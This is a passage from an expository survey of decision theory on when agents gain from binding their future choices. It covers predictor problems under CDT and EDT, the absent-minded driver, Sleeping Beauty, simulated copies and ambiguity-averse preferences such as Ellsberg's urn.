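| Both boxes, bet on accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet on accurate | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet on inaccurate | $125 | $25 |

Schwarz favours a version of CDT in which an agent may choose an option only if that option still looks best once the agent takes its own choice into account. We can call such an option stable. If several options are stable, the agent should pick the one it expects to turn out best.

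Suppose the agent makes the choices one at a time. Unless it has tossed the coin, it will trust the predictor at the second stage and bet that she was accurate. Knowing this, it can settle on one box at the first stage. It then expects to find the $100 and win the $25, and switching to both boxes would only make it lose the bet. Taking both boxes is also stable, but earns only $25. So the agent takes one box, bets that the forecast was accurate, and collects $125.

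Suppose the agent must settle both choices at once. If it settles on the first row of the table, it can be confident that the predictor expected one box, in which case the fourth row would pay $50 more. Every other row without the coin is unstable in the same way. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the forecast was inaccurate, which is worth $75 because the two forecasts are then equally likely. A CDT agent may choose this plan, but one that follows Schwarz's version of CDT won't carry it out if it makes the choices one at a time, because it will take one box at the first stage.

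This agent does $50 better if it leaves the second choice to its later self than if it binds that choice in advance. Schwarz explains that control over both choices lets the agent get more out of whatever the predictor has put in the box, but also makes it likely that the predictor has put less there.

The example also complicates the idea of a value of commitment, because the value CDT assigns to a policy can depend on whether the agent expects to follow it. While the agent expects to take one box and collect $125, it judges that taking both boxes and betting against the forecast would bring $175. The $50 difference is not a reliable limit on what the agent would pay to bind itself to that combination. If it decided to pay, it would have to conclude that the predictor had foreseen this, and the combination would then be worth −$25.

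Some versions of CDT avoid the mismatch by letting an agent choose any stable option, not only the most promising one. The agent may then toss the coin at the first stage and carry out the plan. Schwarz shows that under this more permissive theory, the rest of an acceptable plan always remains acceptable as long as the agent learns nothing relevant while carrying it out.

His own theory lacks this property too, as a case with two buttons shows. The agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and a predictor has already foreseen both choices. If the predictor expected the agent to press only the first button, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If the predictor expected anything else, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

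At the start, the only stable plan is to press both buttons for $10. Pressing only the first is unstable, because an agent that planned to do so would rather press neither and get $15. Once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer get the $15. Stopping there is now stable and yields $12, so under Schwarz's theory the agent should abandon its plan to press both.

Schwarz doubts that such mismatches are a flaw in CDT. He argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of another person. Neal gives a different reason for taking the insurance case less seriously, arguing that staging it, unlike staging the ordinary Newcomb's problem, would require fantastic technology.

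### Paying not to be offered a choice

A follower of CDT may even pay to avoid an offer it is free to decline. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both think her forecast is 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing money, so buying it loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

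CDT values each box using the probabilities that the buyer holds before deciding. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the seller expected the buyer to take box 1 and box 2 respectively, and *p*₀ the probability that she expected it to take neither. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is a half or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so under CDT the buyer should pay $1 for it.

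Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she won't make the offer if it pays her $0.20. The buyer can't bind itself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday.

On Monday, a follower of CDT sees its Tuesday purchase as an outside observer would. It knows that it will buy a box and that the box will probably be empty. Because it expects to lose $0.25 on the purchase, it pays the $0.20 instead. It loses that money for certain, although it could have lost nothing by declining both offers.

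The usual defence of CDT's reversal in Newcomb's problem doesn't apply here, because the seller has already made her forecast by Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the two views differ only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. The problem is the purchase on Tuesday, since the payment on Monday is sensible given what the buyer will do. They note that someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

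The seller can make money without predicting the buyer very accurately. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A follower of CDT will still think that one of them is worth at least $1.05, and the seller will make an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about five cents, on each sale. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

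In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On his version of CDT, neither box is a stable choice, because deciding to take one makes the buyer think the money is in the other. Buying nothing is also unstable, because it suggests both boxes are full, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee what an undecided buyer will end up doing, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. If she can, Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, although he allows that the theory might give no advice. In that case, someone who expected to buy a box anyway would be right to pay on Monday.

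This reply works best when the buyer is unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she expects the buyer to choose at random. They want a theory that also guides agents who know that others can predict them, such as a computer program whose code the seller has read.

Schwarz finds a related case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. The predictor has foreseen both choices. If she expected no swap, she left the agent's box empty and put $100 in the next. If she expected a swap, she put an invoice for $100 in the agent's box and left the next one empty. Swapping is $40 better in either case, so an agent that follows CDT will swap. It will end up $60 poorer, while an agent that doesn't swap will break even. The CDT agent would pay up to $60 to rule out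 swapping if it could do so before the forecast, but would refuse even a free commitment afterwards.

Losses like these don't show that CDT always does worse than its rival. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and points out that one can construct such cases for almost any pair of theories.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing CDT so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the policy it would have committed to on Monday. The buyer would then decline to pay $0.20, because buying nothing on either day is better. But if the seller offers the boxes without the earlier decision, the buyer still loses $0.25 on average.

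Following the policy it would have committed to at its first decision makes an agent's choices depend on trivial details of its past. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The agent takes one box, because on Thursday it could still have influenced the forecast. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come on Saturday, after the forecast, and it would take both boxes.

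## Forgetting, copies and not knowing where you are

The proof that updating gives an agent no reason to commit assumes that the agent remembers what it has observed. An agent that forgets may want to bind itself even if its tastes are stable and nobody is forecasting its choices.

A courier hears each morning whether a parcel is waiting in the west or the east. The two locations are equally likely. She can hand the job to a colleague for a small fee or drive to a fork in the road, but by the time she gets there she will have forgotten where the parcel is.

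| | Hand over the job | Drive, turn left | Drive, turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel in the west | $20 | $30 | $0 |
| Parcel in the east | $10 | $0 | $40 |

She can't plan to turn one way for the west and another for the east. Her best policy is to hand over the job if the parcel is in the west, but drive and turn right at the fork if it is in the east, which earns $30 on average. But when she hears "west", she would rather drive and turn left for $30 than take the $20. If she sets off intending to turn left and then forgets, she will turn right and earn nothing. Doing this whenever she hears "west" would cut her average to $20, so beforehand she would pay up to $10 to bind herself to the original policy. If she allows for her own forgetting when she hears "west", she will hand the job over without needing a commitment.

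Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) discuss a problem with this structure in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. They point out that the answer depends on whether the agent can use what it knows now to influence a choice it will make after forgetting. If the courier could remember the word "left" but not the reason for it, she would earn $35 on average by deciding each morning, which is more than she would earn under any policy that fixes a single turn at the fork.

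### Two exits that look the same

Their most famous example is the absent-minded driver. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this and has no way to keep count.

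The driver has to plan the same action for both exits. Always turning off gets him 0 and always driving on gets him 1, so he plans to drive on. When he comes to an exit, he knows his plan takes him past both, so he assigns a probability of one half to being at each. Turning off now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice what he expects from driving on. Yet his tastes haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, because he was certain at the bar that he would reach an exit.

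If he acts on this calculation at the first exit, he gets 0. At the bar, he would have paid up to 1 to stop himself from turning off. He may also notice that someone who turns off at exits never reaches the second one. He must then be at the first exit, where he should drive on, which returns him to his original plan.

The driver can do better if he randomises afresh at each exit. If *p* is the probability that he drives on, then

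EU(p) = p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25, and the best value of *p*, 2/3, is worth 4/3. Tossing a coin once at the bar would not help, because it would only choose between a plan worth 0 and a plan worth 1. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, John Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same decision twice without knowing it.

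The earlier proof fails here because it relied on each act appearing only once in the sum. The driver only ever observes that he is at an exit, but he may act on that observation twice. The value of driving on at one exit therefore depends on what he does at the other.

### What the driver controls

Randomising raises the driver's expected payoff, but he may still want to change his plan on the road. To see why, we need the probability that he is at the first exit. In nine typical trips with *p* = 2/3, the following happens:

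| | Trips | Payoff per trip | Exits reached per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off at the first exit | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Turns off at the second exit | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Drives past both | 4 | 1 | 2 |

He reaches an exit 15 times in all, nine of them at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein take this long-run proportion, 3/5, as his probability of being at the first exit.

Suppose that he can now choose a new value of *p* for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the new value is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is therefore

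0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

Keeping the probability of driving on at 2/3 gives him an expected payoff of 1.6, but switching to 1/3 would give him 1.8. From the bar, a probability of 1/3 is worth only 1. If he revises his plan and his beliefs until he no longer wants to change either, he settles on 4/9. That is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, from the bar, so at the bar he would give up as much as about 0.15 to fix the probability at 2/3.

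Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the example contains no paradox or inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit decides only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, so he expects to drive on there with probability 2/3.

If he turns off now, he gets 4 if this is the second exit and 0 if it is the first:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 8/5.

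If he drives on from the first exit, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from what he does at the next one. If he drives on from the second, he gets 1:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so any probability of driving on would be just as good at that moment, and he has no reason either to follow his plan or to depart from it. But if he knew that he favoured one act, his beliefs about his location would shift, and the other act would become better. Driving on with probability 2/3 is the only plan in this problem that passes the test.

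The driver expects 8/5 at an exit but expected only 4/3 at the bar, because the longer trips pay better and he reaches more exits on them. The nine trips in the table bring him 12 in total, or 4/3 per trip. If we count a trip's payoff once for each exit reached on it, the total is 24 over 15 exits, or 8/5. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, observe that absent-mindedness can change probabilities in this way without any new information.

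In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that the plan stands if the driver controls only his present act, but they deny that this is the only reasonable way to understand his situation. They ask why a driver who changes his mind at one exit should think this tells him nothing about what he will do at the next, where everything will look the same. Their question resembles the dispute between EDT and CDT. A driver who treats his choice at the other exit as fixed reasons like a follower of CDT, whereas one who thinks he will probably choose the same way at both exits treats his present choice as some evidence about the other.

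The reply by Aumann and his co-authors also depends on the driver being able to randomise. Suppose he can't, and has planned to drive on. Even if he controls only his present act, turning off is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1, so he wants to deviate. A plan to turn off is also unstable. With that plan, he would be certain that he was at the first exit, and if he drove on, he would turn off at the second and collect 4. Piccione and Rubinstein think the example is most paradoxical in this form, and they see no reason why a definition of rational behaviour should assume that the agent has a random device.

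### One awakening or two

The driver has a self-locating belief, a belief about where or when one is in the world. He could know every fact about the highway and his own habits and still not know which exit he had reached. The usual rule for updating beliefs handles this kind badly because it never lets an agent give up a certainty. Someone who is certain on Monday that it is Monday should give up that belief on Tuesday.

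The standard example for studying these beliefs is the Sleeping Beauty problem, described in Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the rules, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she then give to heads?

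Halfers say Sleeping Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2. She knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. They give Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails a probability of 1/4 each. Thirders say the probability of heads is 1/3, because there are three awakenings she can't tell apart and only one of them follows heads. If we repeated the experiment many times, the coin would land heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of the awakenings would follow heads, so long-run frequencies don't settle the question.

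The driver's probability of 3/5 follows the thirder rule, because it counts every time he reaches an exit. A halfer would instead divide each trip equally among the exits reached on it. In the table of nine trips, this gives the first exit 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 out of 9, or a probability of 2/3. With that belief, the driver would value driving on at 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and turning off at 4/3. He would then want to abandon the best plan even if he controlled only his present act.

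Piccione and Rubinstein don't commit to either rule, but they describe a bet that exposes halfers to a loss. Adapted to Beauty's problem, the bet is offered at every awakening, and it wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who follows CDT values the bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 and accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so on Sunday the policy of accepting is worth −$0.45.

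A thirder who follows CDT refuses this bet. Yet the thirder rule can also go wrong if Beauty combines it with EDT. The table compares this bet with one that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 at each awakening after tails. With EDT, Beauty treats her choice as evidence that she will choose the same way at the other awakening, so she counts a loss of $2 after tails, even though the thirder rule has already given tails extra weight for its two awakenings.

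| Value of accepting | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, judged on Sunday | −$0.45 | $0.50 |
| CDT with the halfer rule | $0.05 | $1.00 |
| CDT with the thirder rule | −$0.30 | $0.33 |
| EDT with the halfer rule | −$0.45 | $0.50 |
| EDT with the thirder rule | −$0.97 | −$0.33 |

On Sunday, the CDT halfer would pay up to $0.45 to stop herself from accepting the first bet, and the EDT thirder would pay up to $0.50 to make herself accept the second. The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer follow the best policy for both bets. Whether a decision procedure gives Beauty a reason to commit therefore depends on which rule she uses for her self-locating beliefs.

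Armstrong notes that followers of EDT with the halfer rule generally make the same decisions as followers of CDT with the thirder rule, and he proposes leaving out the disputed probabilities. His anthropic decision theory uses the chance of the coin, the agent's aims, and links between its decision and those of its copies that hold if they all believe in them. The right choice then depends on how much Beauty cares about her other awakenings. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a ticket for *x* dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she cares about her total winnings, buying is worth 0.5 × (1 − *x*) − 0.5 × 2*x*, so she should pay at most a third of a dollar. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, she should pay up to half a dollar. She bets like a thirder in the first case and a halfer in the second, without assigning a probability to its being Monday. Armstrong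 also assumes that an agent can commit its future selves, unless they won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can therefore bind both her later selves, but on Monday she can't bind her Tuesday self, who won't remember the commitment. Armstrong describes the theory as a version of UDT for such problems, and he claims that following it brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

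### Being inside the prediction

As in counterfactual mugging, a follower of CDT may cooperate with a predictor if it suspects that it is the copy she is using to make her forecast. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box would then cause her to put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the agent is the original, taking one box only costs it $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with a probability of one half for each, taking one box is better by

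0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A probability of just over 1/1,001 of being the copy would be enough to favor taking only one box, if the copy cares about the original's money. The predictor may not run a copy, but Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is bound to act exactly as it does.

If the predictor is less reliable, the agent again has to choose between the halfer and thirder rules. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. The agent makes one choice after heads and two after tails, just as Beauty wakes once or twice. The probability that the agent is in the simulation is 1/4 by the halfer rule and 1/3 by the thirder rule. With the usual sums, a follower of CDT takes one box under either rule, but with smaller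 prizes the rules can lead to different choices. If the opaque box may contain only $2,500, the expected value before the coin toss is $1,875 for taking one box and $1,625 for taking both. A thirder expects to gain 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167, by taking one box, and so follows the better policy. By the same calculation, a halfer expects to lose $125 by taking one box, so takes both, and would have paid up to $250 beforehand to commit to taking one.

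Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the thirder rule always supports the best plan in problems like the driver's, if the agent controls only its present act. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this result extends to problems with other agents or predictors whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. They describe each such relation with a dependence function, which maps the agent's probabilities over its acts to the other party's probabilities over its own. They judge policies ex ante by EDT's standard, so adopting a policy counts as evidence about everyone whose behaviour depends on it.

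In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora has to make the decision twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as having cooperated only if she stays silent both times. In that case Dorothea gets 3 for staying silent and 5 for testifying. Otherwise she gets 0 for staying silent and 2 for testifying. If Dorothea stays silent with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to do so on each occasion with probability

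F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

A simple procedure would produce this function, even though it looks arbitrary. On each occasion, Theodora could run three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 do what most of them do, and otherwise do the opposite. Since there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, the thirder rule gives Dorothea a 6/7 probability of being in a simulation, where staying silent may cause Theodora to stay silent too.

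With these beliefs, CDT allows Dorothea to follow any of three policies, meaning that if she expects to follow one of them, no other act looks better.

| Probability that Dorothea stays silent | Expected utility ex ante |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

The third policy is best ex ante, but the second is the worst of all her possible policies. CDT permits it because the test considers only small changes. A policy passes if shifting slightly towards any act would not, to a first approximation, raise its expected utility ex ante. The best policy always passes when the dependence function is smooth enough, but a policy at a local minimum of expected utility can pass too. If Dorothea expected to settle on the second policy, she would give up about 0.52 in expected utility to bind herself to the third.

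How much Cooper and colleagues can prove depends on the dependence function:

| Dependence function | What CDT recommends, given suitable self-locating beliefs |
|---|---|
| A polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients | The best policy is among its recommendations, and simulations can reproduce the dependence exactly |
| Continuous | In a series of ever closer simulation models, some of its recommendations approach the best policies |
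| Differentiable | The best policy is among its recommendations, even if no set of simulations reproduces the whole function |
| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make it recommend the best policy |

For differentiable functions, they introduce a generalised thirder rule that needs no simulations. The more strongly another party responds to small changes in the agent's policy, the more weight the rule gives to the possibility that the agent is that party.

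A sharp cutoff shows why discontinuity causes trouble. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least one half. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of exactly one half, which is worth $1,000,500. An agent that takes one box slightly less often loses the million, and one that does so slightly more often loses a few dollars. No single rate describes how the prediction responds to small changes in this policy, so the method that works for differentiable functions has no rate to match.

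The impossibility result in the last row requires only modest conditions. The agent must assign some probability to being an exact copy of itself if such a copy might exist, must think that its act makes the copy more likely to act the same way, and must assign zero probability to being in a situation that can't arise. The positive results also require each party to randomise independently every time it acts, once the policies are fixed. Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is needed.

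### When evidence gets worse

Copying can also change what an agent believes about its past, which can give it a reason to bind itself in advance. Many philosophers hold that people should proportion their beliefs to their current evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues against this with a case in which evidence deteriorates. A man decides on Monday to build a perfect duplicate of himself and his surroundings. By Saturday the duplicate exists and has the same experiences and apparent memories, so the man's evidence no longer favours his being the original. If he follows his evidence, he will pay $0.90 on Monday for a ticket worth $1 if he once went to school, then sell it back on Saturday for $0.60. On Monday he is almost certain that he went to school, so he would pay up to about $0.40 to prevent the sale. Schwarz thinks the man should keep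 his Monday belief, since he expected everything that happened and none of it bore on whether he was the original. Some philosophers reply that rational belief depends only on one's present state of mind, so past beliefs are irrelevant. Schwarz answers that rationality also governs how a mind changes over time, and that a person who watches someone put two apples in an empty box and take one out should believe that one is left. A man who keeps his Monday belief turns down the $0.60 on Saturday without having to bind himself.

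## Preferences that are not expected utility

An agent can want a commitment even if nobody predicts its choices, it forgets nothing and its tastes never change. The proof that updating gives an agent no reason to commit assumed that the agent values each policy by its expected utility, which requires a single probability for each possibility. People often don't have such probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity, and many of the decision rules they have proposed for it can give an agent a reason to bind itself.

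### Ninety balls in an urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the chance of red. For the same reason, they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black justifies both choices, since black would have to be less likely than red for the first choice and more likely for the second.

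An agent makes both choices if it holds one prior for each possible number of yellow balls and, like the ambiguity-averse agent mentioned earlier, judges each bet by the prior under which that bet does worst.

Now suppose the prize is $100 and the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before betting. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins automatically. If not, it must bet on red or black. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) gives a case with this structure. There, the colours stand for low, medium and high sensitivity of the climate to carbon dioxide, and each prior is the opinion of a scientist advising the government.

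| Number of yellow balls | 0 | 30 | 60 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw: plan to bet on red | $33.33 | $66.67 | $100 | $33.33 |
| Before the draw: plan to bet on black | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| After "not yellow": bet on red | $33.33 | $50 | $100 | $33.33 |
| After "not yellow": bet on black | $66.67 | $50 | $0 | $0 |

Before the draw, the agent wants to bet on black, because that plan wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix. But once it hears "not yellow", it bets on red. So it would pay up to $33.33 beforehand to have someone else place the bet on black, or to avoid the announcement and bet on "black or yellow" at the start.

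An agent that knew the mix would not have this conflict. With fewer than 30 yellow balls, black is the better bet both before and after the announcement, and with more than 30, red is. The agent with many priors changes its mind because the announcement changes its worst case. Beforehand, the number of yellow balls doesn't affect the chance that the plan of betting on black will win, since a yellow ball wins just as a black one does. After "not yellow", the worst case for the same bet is that there were 60 yellow balls, because then none are black.

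Branch separability holds in this example. The agent's bet after "not yellow" changes neither what it wins on a yellow ball nor the chance of drawing one. The proof fails because the value of a policy is now

min over P of Σₒ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o, P).

For any one prior P, the sum splits by observation as before. But the prior that gives the lowest total depends on the whole policy, including what the agent would receive after other observations.

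Under a more cautious rule, the agent prefers one bet to another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior. This avoids the reversal by often leaving bets unranked. Bastianello and colleagues report that such preferences stay consistent when the agent updates each prior separately. In the urn problem, though, a bet on red is better under some priors and a bet on black is better under others, both before and after the announcement, so an agent that has to bet still needs some other way to decide.

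### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

Hammond argued in 1988 that an agent can avoid such conflicts in general only by maximising expected utility. He considered an agent that obeys consequentialism, and so chooses afresh at each point in a decision tree.

After hearing "not yellow", an agent of this kind bets the same way whether a yellow ball would have paid $100 or nothing. For its plans to match its later choices, it must plan the same bet in both cases. It therefore has to rank "red or yellow" against "black or yellow" the same way it ranks red against black. More generally, if two gambles pay the same in some event, changing that shared payment can't change which gamble the agent prefers. Ellsberg's choices violate this rule, called the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made a foundation of expected utility theory.

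Hammond concluded that an agent that meets both requirements in every decision tree must maximise expected utility, as long as small changes in probability don't change its choices abruptly. Epstein and Le Breton reached a similar result in 1993, that under minimal assumptions only an expected utility maximiser can learn over time without reversing its preferences (reported in Halpern and Leung, *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, 2015).

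The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that this reasoning assumes what it is meant to prove. For an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, the value of winning on red can depend on what the rest of the gamble offers. If the agent ignores the yellow branch once the ball turns out not to be yellow, it treats the branches as separate, which is inconsistent with its own preferences. Machina proposed that the agent keep evaluating the whole gamble, including the risks it has already borne. In the urn problem, it would still compare "black or yellow" with "red or yellow" after the announcement, so it would bet on black as planned and would not need a commitment.

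Machina illustrated this with a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. If she considered only what was still possible, she would have to agree, and would face the same request after every toss.

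A defender of Hammond can answer that the mother cares about fairness, so "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat". If outcomes are described this way, she may be maximising expected utility after all. This answer doesn't help with the urn, where the agent cares only about money. But Machina's proposal has the odd consequence there that two agents with the same evidence, tastes and remaining bets may choose differently because one would have won $100 on a yellow ball and the other nothing.

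### Keeping the worst case without the conflict

Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that an agent that judges by worst cases can avoid the conflict if its set of priors is "rectangular". A set is rectangular if it contains every prior that can be formed by taking the probability of each announcement from one prior in the set and the probabilities given each announcement from any others.

The priors for the urn fail the test. If there are 60 yellow balls, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3. If there are none, the probability of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Combining the two gives red a probability of 1/9, even though the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. Bastianello and colleagues work out the full enlarged set, in which the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. With this set, the worst case of planning to bet on black drops to $0, while the worst case of planning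 to bet on red stays at $33.33, so the agent plans to bet on red and later does so.

The conflict is gone, but the agent now ignores odds it knows. Before the draw, it values a simple bet on red at $11.11 and a simple bet on "black or yellow" at $0, so it prefers a known one-in-three chance of winning to a known two-in-three chance. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, whom Bastianello and colleagues quote, object to imposing consistency this broadly. They find it compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect.

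Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If the agent were told only whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular. Epstein and Schneider's result is therefore compatible with the earlier one by Epstein and Le Breton, which requires consistency whatever the agent might learn. Halpern and Leung warn that real beliefs are often not rectangular.

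Hanany and Klibanoff instead change how the agent updates its beliefs, so that the plan that was best before the observation remains best after it. For instance, on hearing "not yellow", the agent could discard every prior with more than 30 yellow balls. The worst-case expected payoff is then $50 for black and $33.33 for red, so the agent keeps to its plan. But if a yellow ball had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red and would have had no reason to discard those priors. Its beliefs about the urn therefore depend on which bets it was offered.

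Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, treats these updating rules as equivalent to committing to the earlier plan, and shows what an agent can lose without them. Suppose a voter must choose between the status quo, worth 0 to him, and a new policy that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1. On average the new policy is worth 0.5, so he favours it. A politician who wants to keep the status quo arranges an experiment that will report either "A" or "B". One letter means the policy is good and the other means it is bad, but nobody knows which.

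The voter learns nothing useful from the report, but whichever letter appears, he must allow that it might prove the policy bad. If he judges by the worst case, he votes for the status quo. Before the experiment, he would have given up as much as 0.5 to bind himself to vote for the new policy. If the politician had been required to explain the letters, she could have got him to vote for the status quo at most three quarters of the time. Cheng proves that the politician gains nothing from being vague if the voter is dynamically consistent and both of them judge by worst cases.

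Sophisticated choice leaves the agent's priors and updating alone, so in the urn problem the agent still wants the commitment.

| Repair | Bet after "not yellow" | Value of commitment | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count risks already borne (Machina) | Black | $0 | Choosing only by what it can still win |
| Enlarge the set of priors (Epstein and Schneider) | Red | $0 | Its knowledge that a third of the balls are red |
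| Update so that the plan stays best (Hanany and Klibanoff) | Black | $0 | Beliefs that don't depend on the bets on offer |
| Sophisticated choice | Red | $33.33 | Half the value of the best policy |

### When the agent rebuilds its priors

These repairs assume that the agent keeps using at least some of its original priors. Halpern and Leung give an example of why it might not want to. An agent thinks that a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and holds one prior for each value in that range. It tosses the coin 100 times and updates each prior separately. The set doesn't change, because each prior already assigned probability 1 to its own value. To learn about the coin, the agent has to do something else, such as giving more weight to the priors that gave the observed tosses a higher probability.

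Many organisations build a new set of priors around their latest estimate. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) shows how this can overturn a plan. Suppose a firm can take a safe option worth 0.3, or a risky one worth 1 if demand is high and −1 if it is low. Its priors put the probability of high demand between 0.3 and 0.7. It then receives a signal of high demand that is right 80% of the time.

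If the firm updates each prior, its new range runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. In the worst case the risky option is worth 2 × 0.63 − 1, or about 0.26, so the firm takes the safe option, as it had planned. But if it builds a new range of 0.7 to 0.9 around its updated estimate of 0.8, the risky option is worth 0.4 in the worst case, and the firm takes it. Assuming it would have chosen the safe option after the opposite signal, the firm would have paid up to about 0.014 before the signal to prevent itself from taking the risk.

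Yanç distinguishes two sources of disagreement between an agent that commits itself at the start and one that chooses as it goes. In the urn problem, the agent keeps its original priors, but the announcement changes which one gives the worst case. In the firm's problem, the firm replaces its priors. Making the original set of priors rectangular removes the disagreement in the urn problem, but it doesn't stop the firm from building a new set later. Committed and uncommitted choice agree in every problem only if both sources are absent.

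It is hard to avoid the second source while still learning. A signal multiplies the odds of high demand by the same number under every prior, here by four. Before the signal, the highest odds in the firm's set were 5.4 times the lowest, and updating each prior keeps that ratio the same. In the rebuilt range the ratio is 3.9, so the firm has become more confident than it would be if it had updated its old priors. Yanç proves that if a set starts with more than one prior, and evidence can be arbitrarily weak and varied enough, no rule for rebuilding the set can always agree with the updated old set and also narrow to the truth.

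Yanç's "price of relearning" is how much commitment is worth to a sophisticated agent that rebuilds its priors, judged by the earlier standard. A high value doesn't imply that the earlier standard was right, and the firm's new range may be based on better statistics than its old one.

### Regret and lost opportunities

An agent that lacks probabilities can also try to minimise regret. The regret of an act in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff any act on the menu would have brought in that state. Under minimax regret, the agent picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. Because regret depends on the menu, an agent that loses an option may rank the remaining options differently.

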